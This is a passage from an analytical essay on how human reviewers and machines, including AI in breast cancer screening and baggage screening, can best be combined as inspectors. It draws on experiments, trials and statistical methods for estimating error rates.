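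A reviewer should at least be more likely to step in when the machine is badly wrong. Sele and Chugunova tested this in 2021 with 292 students at ETH Zurich, and describe the results in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. The students used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. The researchers had matched the two sources so that their estimates were almost identical, and told the students that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

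When the students had to accept the estimate as it was, they chose the model 66% of the time. Letting them adjust it raised this by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate, although the loss wasn't statistically significant for estimates from the model. The students were also less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small errors, and when they did, they tended to change them by less.

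The most likely reason is that the students had no information beyond what the model had. The model makes a large error when someone does much better or worse than their profile suggests, and a student who sees the same sort of profile cannot identify those cases, as with the hairline cracks. A teacher who knew the person might well have caught the error. The experiment is therefore good evidence against relying on a reviewer who has only the machine's information, but weaker evidence against human review in general.

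### When attention has a cost

A person may also decide that an item isn't worth a close look. *Human and Machine*, by Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, models a reviewer who makes the best possible decisions but needs mental effort to examine an item. A look takes more effort the more it is expected to reduce the reviewer's uncertainty. In the basic version, the machine can check only part of the evidence. An item it passes is certainly sound, but an item it flags is only more likely to be defective.

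Let a correct decision be worth 1 unit, and let λ be the cost of removing one unit of uncertainty. Write *K* for e^(1/λ), which is large when attention is cheap. The reviewer then looks at an item only if its probability of being defective lies between

1/(*K* + 1)  and  *K*/(*K* + 1)

and is right with probability *K*/(*K* + 1) on the items they look at. Outside this range, the reviewer goes with the more likely answer without looking.

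If *K* is 4, the range runs from 20% to 80% and a look is right 80% of the time. When 10% of the line's 1,000 items are defective, which is below this range, the reviewer passes them all without looking, missing 100 defects and raising no false alarms. If a machine first clears 800 sound items with certainty, half of the remaining 200 are defective, so looking is worthwhile. The reviewer then misses 20 defects and raises 20 false alarms. Accuracy rises from 90% to 96%, but using the machine also creates work for the reviewer and causes the false alarms.

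The same can happen to someone who was already looking. If 25% of items were defective and the machine cleared half of all items, the results per 1,000 items would be:

| | Misses | False alarms | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the machine | 183 | 17 | 100 |
| With the machine | 50 | 50 | 156 |

Effort without the machine is set to 100. The machine removes the items it can settle and leaves an evenly mixed pile, which takes the most effort to sort. If concentrating were easy enough for the reviewer to be right 95% of the time, the same machine would reduce the effort by about a third. So in this model, the machine adds work for the people who presumably need help most, those whose attention is already stretched.

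Boyacı and colleagues prove that, in their model, a reviewer's expected accuracy is never lower with the machine than without it. They don't establish whether the reviewer and the machine together are more accurate than the machine alone. They also assume that the reviewer gives the machine's verdict exactly the right weight, which the participants in the dot experiments did not do.

### The average team

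Many experiments make only the easier comparison, with people working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected experiments that had measured all three: the human, the AI and the two together. From 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, they kept 74, with 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. They expressed each effect as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

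| Comparison | Effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – when the human was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| – tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – tasks of creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

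On average, people did better with the AI than without it, but the team did worse than the better of the two alone. Two rows apply to an inspection line, where the options are fixed and the machine is the better inspector, and both are negative.

In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. They illustrate this with one study that used the same design for several tasks:

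| Task | Human | AI | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, people would have reached 69% by siding with the AI on a random 78% of disagreements, so they showed no sign of knowing which of its answers to reject. With the birds, choosing at random between people's answers and the AI's could not have beaten the 81% that people scored alone, so they must have had some idea of when the AI was right.

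Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. This matches the dot experiments, where the strength ratings went unused. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the human and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (0.22), but this estimate rests on four effect sizes and is too uncertain to support a conclusion.

Results vary greatly between experiments, so the average effect is a poor forecast for any particular inspection line. The average may also depend on the period. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall effect was no longer clearly positive or negative when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

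A reviewer of an early draft made a more basic objection, which appears in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. The reviewer argued that people supervise algorithms in high-stakes work because they fear rare, serious errors, and that comparing average performance leaves out the benefit of catching them. Even an error rate of 0.1%, the reviewer noted, can cripple a software system. The reviewer is right about the measure, because on the line the human's value at a cost ratio of 20 comes entirely from catching a few expensive misses, which would hardly show in an average that counted all errors equally. But the reviewer assumed that people catch the serious errors, and Sele and Chugunova's students did the opposite.

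*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the same 74 papers and finds that few of the experiments gave people much chance to learn when the AI was reliable, for example by telling them the right answer afterwards. There was tentative evidence of better teamwork in studies with such feedback. Explanations were associated with gains when people also got feedback and with losses when they didn't. Since the studies differed in many other ways, feedback may not be the cause. Bartlett and McCarley's participants got feedback on every trial and still did worse than the aid, though 150 trials may be too few to learn from.

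*AutoAnalysis* (2026) is an automated version of the 2024 analysis, by the same researchers. The October 2026 update has 1,955 effect sizes comparing human–AI teams with people alone, and puts the benefit of teaming at 0.53. Only 171 effect sizes also allow a comparison with the AI alone, and for these the teams fall short of the better party by 0.35 (confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The interval overlaps the earlier one, so teams haven't clearly got worse, but there is no sign of improvement either.

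Individual tasks can still show the opposite result. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), one group of people decided how much stock to order after seeing a conventional algorithm's recommendation, and another after seeing a language model's recommendation based on the algorithm's. The second group scored about 10% higher than the better of the first group and the language model working alone. A person ordering stock can improve on a suggestion by adjusting the amount, whereas an inspector can only accept or reverse a verdict.

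### Before, with or after the person's own judgement

The manager must also decide when the reviewer sees the machine's verdict. A reviewer who sees it before or with the item can set the right criterion and save effort. At equal costs, even the ideal reviewer prevents less than one error by examining all 865 items the machine passes, so it would be better to skip them.

But the reviewer's verdict is then no longer independent of the machine's, so the manager mustn't combine the two again. If the ideal reviewer rejects an item that the machine passed, the item has a 69% probability of being defective, because this reviewer demands such strong evidence after a pass. A manager who multiplied the machine's odds by the human's usual likelihood ratio of 8 would get a probability of only 9% and ship the item. When the reviewer sees the machine's verdict first, the manager should accept the reviewer's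 decision.

People seem to rely on a machine's verdict about as heavily whether it comes before the item or with it. Bartlett and McCarley cite a 2006 study by Wiegmann and colleagues that found similar reliance either way. One of the baggage-screening experiments also varied when the aid's verdict appeared, with similar results.

Asking for the person's verdict before showing the machine's is a bigger change. The two verdicts can then share mistakes only because of the item or the inspectors' training, and the manager can measure the person's error rates without the machine's influence. The person can still revise the verdict after seeing the machine's, as long as the manager keeps the original. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, report that making people think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by giving their own first, can reduce over-reliance. Where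 the problem is disuse, as in the dot experiments, asking for the person's verdict first could make it worse, since people may be reluctant to give up an answer they have committed to.

The manager can avoid that risk by not asking the person to combine the two verdicts. If the person judges each item without seeing the machine's verdict, and the line scraps only what both flag, there are 32.5 errors at equal costs. The ideal reviewer would make 27, but a reviewer who used the machine as poorly as the baggage screeners did would make about 80.

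## Results from medical and airport screening

The largest tests of people and machines inspecting together come from breast cancer screening, which finds cancer in only about five or six of every thousand women screened.

### Double reading

Many European programmes have two radiologists read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays). In Germany, if both find the images normal, the woman needs no further tests. If either flags them, a panel of radiologists discusses the case and decides whether to recall her. Other programmes use arbitration, in which a third reader settles any disagreement. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a British study, describes such a procedure.

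In the German procedure, either party can flag a case, and a panel then inspects the flagged cases again. The first stage keeps misses low and the panel removes false alarms, so a machine that raises more false alarms at the first stage does not necessarily cause more recalls.

AI had a different role in double reading in each of three studies. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports cancers and recalls in MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists and an AI all read the same women's images. *Nationwide real-world implementation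 of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a German observational study in which radiologists chose whether to use the AI.

| | MASAI | ScreenTrustCAD | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised | Paired, not randomised | Observational |
| Women analysed | 105,915 | 55,581 | 461,818 |
| Role of the AI | Decides who gets two readers, and supports them | Replaces one reader | Labels normal cases and warns of suspicious ones |
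| Cancers found per 1,000, without and with AI | 5.0 and 6.4 | 4.5 and 4.7 | 5.7 and 6.7 (adjusted) |
| Recalls per 1,000, without and with AI | 19 and 21 | 29 and 28 | 38 and 37 (adjusted) |
| Change in readings | 44% fewer | 50% fewer first readings | Not measured directly |
| Cancers between screenings per 1,000, without and with AI | 1.76 and 1.55 | The design can't compare them | Not yet reported |

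### Sorting women by risk

In MASAI, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which were 7% of the total. Radiologists could see the score from the start. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images, but radiologists were told to display these marks only at the end of their own reading.

For most women, then, the rule was to follow a single reviewer who knew the machine's score. The contingent criterion model recommends that such a reviewer demand less evidence when the machine gives an item a high risk score. Hernström and colleagues intended this, and wanted radiologists to know how common cancer was at each score so that they would recall fewer healthy women at low risk and miss fewer cancers at high risk.

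The radiologists still used their own judgement when the machine flagged an examination. It labelled 655 examinations as extra-high risk, and the radiologists were told to recall all of these women except for obvious false alarms. They recalled 39% of them.

Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the group with ordinary double reading. The AI group had only seven more false recalls (772 against 765). Removing the second reader should normally lower the hit rate, so the AI must have helped the remaining reader more than a colleague's independent reading would have. But the trial changed the number of readers, the scores and the marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show whether a radiologist and the AI together did better than the better of the two alone.

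The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that were diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. It did show that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse on this measure, which was the aim of the trial.

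Sensitivity, the medical name for the hit rate, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. The apparent improvement depends on how the researchers counted misses, because a missed cancer enters the calculation only if it comes to light as an interval cancer. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but, based on the published rates, only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93).

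Most of the extra cancers would probably not have become apparent within two years. Some would presumably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may help. Others might never have caused harm. Chance may also have put more cancers in one group. If both groups had contained the same 355 cancers and only the interval cancers had fallen, sensitivity would have risen to about 77%. The next screening round should help show how many of the extra cancers the AI merely found sooner.

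### Replacing one reader

ScreenTrustCAD tests the combination rules more directly. Two radiologists and the AI read each woman's images without knowing the others' verdicts, and a flag from any of the three sent the case to a panel of two radiologists. Dembrower and colleagues could then work out what would have happened with fewer first readers:

| First readers | Sent to the panel | Recalled | Cancers found | False recalls |
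|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 | 1,379 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 | 1,295 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 | 615 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 | 1,447 |

The name "AI alone" is slightly misleading, since the panel still judged everything the AI flagged. This is a both-must-flag rule, with the machine going first.

Adding readers increased both the number of cancers found and the number of cases sent to the panel, as theory predicts when any reader can flag a case. One radiologist with the AI sent 21% more cases to the panel than two radiologists did, but the panel cleared so many of them that recalls fell by 4%. Dembrower and colleagues suggest that people and the AI find different features suspicious, which fits the earlier finding that two people's judgements are more correlated with each other than with a machine's.

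Replacing one radiologist with the AI found 11 more cancers and led to 84 fewer false recalls. The choice between the other arrangements depends on how many false recalls a programme considers as bad as one missed cancer. Going from the AI alone to all three readers finds 23 more cancers and adds 832 false recalls, or about 36 for each extra cancer found. If readings cost nothing, a programme should use the AI alone when its number is below 36 and all three readers when it is higher.

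On these counts, one radiologist with the AI is never the best option, but it saves labour. Adding the second radiologist to that pair finds eight more cancers but takes about 55,600 more readings, or roughly 7,000 per additional cancer. These calculations rest on small numbers of cancers, so the exact thresholds are very uncertain.

The panel seems to have held the AI's flags to a higher standard. It recalled only 87 of the 1,898 women whom the AI alone had flagged (5%), compared with 40% of those flagged by at least one radiologist. Some of that difference is justified, because two radiologists had already passed the images, which is evidence against cancer. But 22% of the 87 had cancer, compared with 15% of the other women recalled, so the panel may have demanded more evidence than usual. Dembrower and colleagues also think that the panel was nudged towards a negative decision, and that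 the study therefore underestimates the AI.

Nobody knows how many of the dismissed women had cancer. Only women with suspicious findings had biopsies, so the study can compare the numbers of cancers found but can't give any reader's true hit rate. Planned follow-up should reveal cancers that the panel wrongly dismissed. But interval cancers can't show which arrangement would have worked best for patients, because all the women went through the same three-reader process.

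### A warning after the first verdict

PRAIM's AI left the first reading to the radiologist when an examination looked suspicious. If the radiologist passed an examination that the AI had rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" warning appeared and the radiologist had to look again. The AI also labelled more than half of all examinations "normal" in the radiologists' worklist before anyone read them. Two radiologists still read every examination, and a flag from either sent it to the panel.

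The safety-net warning appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their verdict in 1,077 of those cases, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues state that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the other radiologist may have flagged some of them independently. The safety net therefore accounts for at most 0.8 extra cancers detected per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with the study's estimated total gain of 1.0 per 1,000 (confidence interval 0.3 to 1.7).

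That estimate depends on a statistical correction. An examination counted in the AI group if at least one radiologist used the AI software to report it. Some radiologists used the AI software for the examinations labelled normal and switched to other software for the rest, partly because the AI software lacked a useful zoom function. This put more of the likely cancers in the comparison group.

Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given the AI's label and the pair of radiologists. Before the correction, the recall rate was higher with AI than without it (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000), but afterwards it was slightly lower. Several checks supported the method, including one that tested an imaginary intervention and correctly found almost no effect, but the study is still weaker evidence than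 a randomised trial.

More than half of the gain came from cancers still confined to the milk ducts, whose detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Some of these cancers would never have become dangerous. The detection rate for invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance.

Perhaps no one needs to read the examinations that the AI labels "normal". In the AI group, reading them led to 1,905 recalls and found 20 cancers, or about 94 false recalls per cancer. Letting the AI pass them would avoid the expense and worry of those false recalls, which would be a net benefit unless missing one cancer is worse than 94 false recalls. It would also save reading time. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that under this arrangement the AI group would still find 16.7% more cancers than ordinary double reading, with 15% fewer recalls.

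But the 20 cancers may understate what careful readers would find. Radiologists spent a median of 30 seconds on an examination without a label and 16 seconds on one labelled normal. In the comparison group, radiologists reading without the AI software found 25 cancers among 107,164 such examinations, or 0.23 per 1,000, compared with 0.13 per 1,000 in the AI group. The label may have made radiologists less attentive, a form of automation bias, although the numbers are small and the two groups differ in other ways.

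### Newer machines and longer follow-up

These studies recruited women between 2021 and 2023, and AI has improved since. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the version used in MASAI with a newer one, using past examinations. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%. The upgrade helped mainly with cancers that radiologists could already find. This fits the earlier argument that a more accurate machine won't necessarily be more independent of the human, so a better score on a test set may not mean a similar improvement in what the machine adds to a radiologist.

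Much older software is a poor basis for judging current machines. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* includes a trial from 2006–2007 in which one reader with CAD found about as many cancers as two readers (7.02 and 7.06 per 1,000) but recalled more women (3.9% against 3.4%). MASAI had a better result with one reader for most women, but the populations and procedures differed as well as the software.

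An inspector's apparent hit rate depends on how long researchers wait for missed cancers to appear. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's AI on 115,973 British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. The AI's hit rate was 54% and the first reader's was 44%. Both were well below the 74% for double reading in MASAI. Some of this gap comes from comparing one reader with two, but the longer follow-up also adds to the number of missed cancers, including some that may not have been visible at screening.

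Google's AI also had a slightly higher false-alarm rate than the first reader (5.7% against 4.8%), so neither was better on both kinds of error. The diagnostic odds ratio is about 19.5 for the AI and 15.4 for the reader. If their errors were independent, the AI should decide alone only within a narrow range of cost ratios, with an upper end 1.3 times the lower. Outside that range, using both should be better. Consistent with this, the simulation of the AI as a second reader found 17.7% more cancers and took 32% less reading time.

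Tests on past examinations can also undervalue a machine. If only the machine flags a woman's images, nobody recalled her at the time, so the researchers may never learn whether she had cancer. *Artificial intelligence (AI) for breast cancer screening* found that replacing one radiologist with AI would have slightly reduced the number of cancers found, whereas ScreenTrustCAD, which acted on AI flags, found an increase. The missing follow-up could account for part of that difference.

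A threshold set on past data doesn't always perform the same way in a live programme. The British researchers had to recalibrate theirs after a change in the images. Dembrower and colleagues set their threshold on older images so that the AI and one radiologist would find 2% more cancers than two radiologists, and in the study they found 4% more.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study of single readers, and estimates a 13% increase in cancers found, with a confidence interval from −17% to +55%. It advises against using this pooled figure because the three studies addressed different questions.

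### Why a good prediction may not help

In an earlier experiment, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) studied how professional radiologists combine AI predictions with their own information. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, according to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which re-analyses their data.

The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), attributes this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. They also ignored the correlation between the two sources, so they counted shared evidence twice.

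The inspection line shows how these mistakes can add up. In the version with hairline cracks, where human and machine tend to miss the same defects, an item that the machine passes and the human flags has true odds of being defective of about 0.05. A reviewer who counts only half of the machine's evidence, on a log scale, would put the odds at 0.14, and one who ignores the correlation would put them at 0.09. The threshold is 0.2 at a cost ratio of 5, so both would still correctly pass the item. A reviewer who makes both mistakes would put the odds at 0.29 and scrap it.

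The researchers then looked for the best way to divide the cases. They concluded that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and very few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. This is the referral rule from the inspection line. It wastes some information, since a perfect reviewer would do better with both sources. But if seeing the prediction doesn't make radiologists more accurate, the programme can still gain by giving the AI the cases it judges better.

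This is compatible with MASAI, which compared whole screening procedures. Radiologists in that trial saw a risk score with instructions for using it, and marks on the image showed them where to look. A mark can help someone find a tumour they had overlooked, even if they are bad at weighing probabilities. The difference in results suggests that the form of the machine's advice matters, but the studies differ in too many ways to isolate that effect.

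*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people again responded too weakly to AI predictions, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy and less because they underestimated the AI's. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident but still didn't make full use of its advice, which makes confident predictions a poor thing to show people.

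The best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and sent the uncertain cases to people, along with the AI's prediction. Nearly all of the benefit came from dividing the cases this way, and showing people the prediction added a negligible amount. This is roughly what the odds formula predicts, since an uncertain prediction provides little evidence.

### How doctors' reliance changes over time

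Experiments are usually too short to show what happens as people get used to a machine. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists reading more than 100,000 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The AI flagged or passed each scan, and the radiologist made the diagnosis. Overall, radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's flags and 97% of its passes.

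At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking so carefully. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled over the period, which would give them a reason to check less. The rejection rate can't distinguish the two explanations, because it doesn't show who was right when the radiologists and the AI disagreed. Patient mortality did not change, but it depends on many things besides diagnostic accuracy.

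Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags and others accepted nearly all of them. If their patients were similar, they can't all have been using the best criterion for accepting a flag. A hospital could learn more by having an independent expert re-read a sample of the cases where the radiologist and the AI disagreed than by trying to raise the agreement rate.

### Learning when to refer

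A referral system can learn from past cases which party to trust. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes one such system, CoDoC. It needs the AI's score, the clinicians' verdict and the true diagnosis for each past case, and from these it estimates which scores mark cases where clinicians are more reliable than the AI. For a new case, it either accepts the AI's verdict or refers the case to clinicians, depending on the score.

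In a retrospective test on British breast screening data, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than double reading with arbitration, at the same miss rate, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. Eisemann and colleagues cite a similar result by Leibig and co-authors, in which an AI classified the cases it was confident about and radiologists read the rest. This combination did better than either the AI or the radiologists alone.

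Both results match the theory of referral, which predicts a gain when the machine's score identifies cases that people judge better than the machine does. But the clinicians had read the old cases as part of an ordinary workload, in which nearly everyone was healthy. If a hospital used such a system, clinicians would read only the referred cases, which would have a different prevalence of disease and perhaps more difficult images. Their error rates could rise or fall, and a retrospective test can't measure by how much.

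### Baggage screening

Airports face the same problem with even rarer targets. *Development of Inert, Polymer-Bonded Simulants for Explosives Detection Systems* describes X-ray equipment that automatically detects explosives and raises an alarm. According to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, such alarms help security officers search the images and make decisions, but only a few studies have examined automated aids for this work.

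Suppose that one bag in a million contains a bomb and that the detector has the same error rates as the machine on the inspection line. The detector would raise about 50,000 alarms per million bags, and at most one would normally be real. The officer still shouldn't ignore every alarm, even though an officer who did so would almost always be right about the bag. By the formula for combining two verdicts, an alarm justifies opening a bag that looks harmless to the officer if missing a bomb is more than 250,000 times as bad as an unnecessary search, as it surely is for an aircraft full of people.

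The right rule is therefore to open every bag that sets off an alarm, whatever the officer sees on the screen. If officers can clear alarms by eye, they open a bag only when both they and the machine flag it, which suits cases where false alarms are the main problem. But the studies in CASRA's newsletter found that people comply less with alarms when fewer of them are true, so an airport can expect officers to comply least where it most needs them to. People also made poor use of a reliable aid in the laboratory search for knives.

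Laboratory results don't give an officer's hit rate for real bombs, and real bombs are too rare to measure it directly. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes the usual substitute, which is to project stored images of weapons and explosives onto the X-rays of passengers' bags. This gives officers feedback and makes threats seem more common, which should counteract the tendency to miss rare targets. It also lets an airport measure performance during ordinary work. But the measured hit rate is for projected threats, and an officer may do worse on a real one that someone has carefully hidden.

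## Finding out who is more reliable

Every rule so far requires knowing the inspectors' error rates. The drone researchers measured their operator's rates, but most managers have only the records of ordinary work. These records usually show what happened to the flagged items and very little about the rest.

### Misses that nobody checks

Suppose the factory has a slow laboratory test that is always right, and the manager uses it only on the 135 items that the machine flags. The test confirms 90 defects and clears 45 items. From these results, the manager would calculate a hit rate of 100% for the machine, because the ten defects it missed were not tested. The manager would also calculate a false-alarm rate of 100%, because the machine flagged every sound item that was tested.

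Statisticians call this verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

Testing a few passed items removes the bias only if the manager weights the results. If the manager also tests a random tenth of the 865 passed items, they should find about one missed defect. Pooling all the tests without weighting gives a hit rate of 99% (90 of 91) and a false-alarm rate of about 34% (45 of 130.5), when the true rates are 90% and 5%. The manager has to count each audited item ten times, because it represents ten passed items. The one missed defect then counts as ten, and the estimated hit rate is 90%.

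The correction can be much larger. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, describe a hypothetical screening programme in which 75 of 100 patients with abnormal scans have a biopsy, but 40 of 400 with normal scans do. The biopsies find 50 cases in the first group and 5 in the second. Correction lowers the hit rate from 91% to 57%.

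This method assumes that only the verdict affected an item's chance of being tested. If a foreman picks the passed items that look odd, the audit will find more defects than a random one would, and scaling up that count will make the machine look worse than it is. The manager should choose the audited items at random.

Even a random audit gives an imprecise estimate of the hit rate when misses are rare. On the line, an audit of one passed item in ten finds no missed defects in about 35% of batches, which gives an estimated hit rate of 100%. In another 26% it finds two or more, and the estimate is 82% or lower. In Cronin and Vickers' example, finding one missed case instead of two raises the corrected hit rate from 77% to 87%. They also discuss a published study that reported a corrected hit rate of 100% for a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer. Finding a single missed case would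 have lowered that rate to 70%.

Waiting for customers to return faulty parts is cheaper than an audit, but it means that passed items are checked less strictly than flagged ones. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, using a better test for positive results than for negative ones makes an inspector's missed faults and false alarms both seem rarer than they are.

### Planted defects

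The manager can avoid searching for misses by planting items whose condition is known. Airports do this with projected threat images. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these projections, seen by 728 security officers at a European airport over four years.

Officers' measured hit rates vary partly because of real differences between officers and partly because of luck, such as getting easy images. The more projected threat images each officer sees, the more of the variation reflects real differences. On average, it took 125 images per officer for real differences to account for 70% of the variation, 214 for 80% and 481 for 90%. In the last half-year, reaching 90% would have taken 728 images, more than any officer had seen. By then, hit rates had risen so far that good officers and very good ones scored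 nearly the same.

Nobody can tell whether the rise came from better detection or from familiarity with the images. The airport kept about 1,000 images in each library and replaced at least 10% of them a year.

The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Officers found 79% of these, a lower rate than for projected threats. But officers who did better on the projections also did better on the real items. An officer whose hit rate on projections was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding a real item. The projections are therefore better for ranking officers than for estimating how many real threats they would catch.

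Part of the problem is that some projected images look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, officers judged that 34% of projected images contained a visible artefact or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags.

For comparing a person with a machine, I would expect artificial defects to be a worse guide than for comparing two people, 

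because an artefact that gives a planted defect away to a person may mean nothing to the machine, or the reverse. The airport's system also didn't record false alarms separately from bags rejected for other reasons, such as oversized liquids. A high hit rate could therefore reflect either ability or a readiness to flag. Planting sound items as well as defective ones would separate the two.

### Estimating error rates without the truth

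In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate error rates from the verdicts alone. They wanted to recover patients' true answers from records that contained mistakes, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains. Applied to inspection, and following the outline in *DAiSEE* (2016), the algorithm has four steps:

1. Guess each item's true state, for example by majority vote.
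2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate the prevalence and each inspector's error rates.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each item is defective, by multiplying likelihood ratios as before.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting an item with a 70% chance of being defective as 0.7 of a defect, until the numbers settle.

An inspector who often disagrees with the others gets higher estimated error rates and so has less influence in the next round. The method assumes that the inspectors' judgements of an item are independent of each other given the item's true state.

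It also needs at least three inspectors. Two inspectors produce four counts (both flag, neither flags, or only one does), and since these add up to a known total, they provide three independent facts. But there are five unknowns: two error rates for each inspector and the prevalence. On the line, these two explanations predict exactly the same counts, apart from rounding:

| | Prevalence | Human's hit rate | Human's false-alarm rate | Machine's hit rate | Machine's false-alarm rate |
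|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 10% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Alternative | 15% | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.06 |

The machine is better on both kinds of error under the true rates, but the human is better on both under the alternative rates. No number of verdicts from these two inspectors could show which set of rates is correct. Verdicts from three inspectors provide seven independent frequencies, just enough to determine the seven unknowns, provided that the inspectors do better than guessing.

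A manager with only two inspectors can estimate their error rates with a method that Hui and Walter published in 1980. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) applies it to groups of items with different scores. The method needs two groups with different defect rates, such as parts from two suppliers. The inspectors' judgements then give six independent proportions from which to estimate six unknowns: the defect rate in each group and two error rates for each inspector. This assumes that each inspector's error rates are the same in both groups, which is risky for people because their criterion for calling an item defective tends to shift with the defect rate.

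Known answers also help in estimating error rates. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the algorithm with only two language models, but started it from 400 human labels and assumed that the models are usually right. The models' verdicts alone couldn't have determined their error rates, so the estimates depend on the labels and the assumption.

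Shared mistakes are harder to fix. Suppose the line has two humans and a more accurate machine, and the humans always make the same mistakes. The algorithm will rate the humans as perfect, because treating their shared verdict as the truth fits the data exactly. It will rate the machine as the worst of the three, with a hit rate of 45%, because the machine flags on average 76.5 of the 170 items that the humans flag.

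Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a milder version of this problem among nine language models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so by a standard formula they were worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent votes

Their majority was right 72% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time if their errors had been independent. Dawid and Skene's algorithm and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of such gaps. An answer counted as right if it agreed with most of 100 human annotators, so some of the shared errors may be on sentences where the annotators' answer is debatable.

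Knowing each judge's true error rates doesn't solve the problem either. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, construct an example with three judges in which a method that uses these rates but assumes independence assigns the wrong answer a probability close to 1. *JABER* (2026) treats agreement more cautiously, tracking both the chance that a label is correct and the chance that the judges share a bias.

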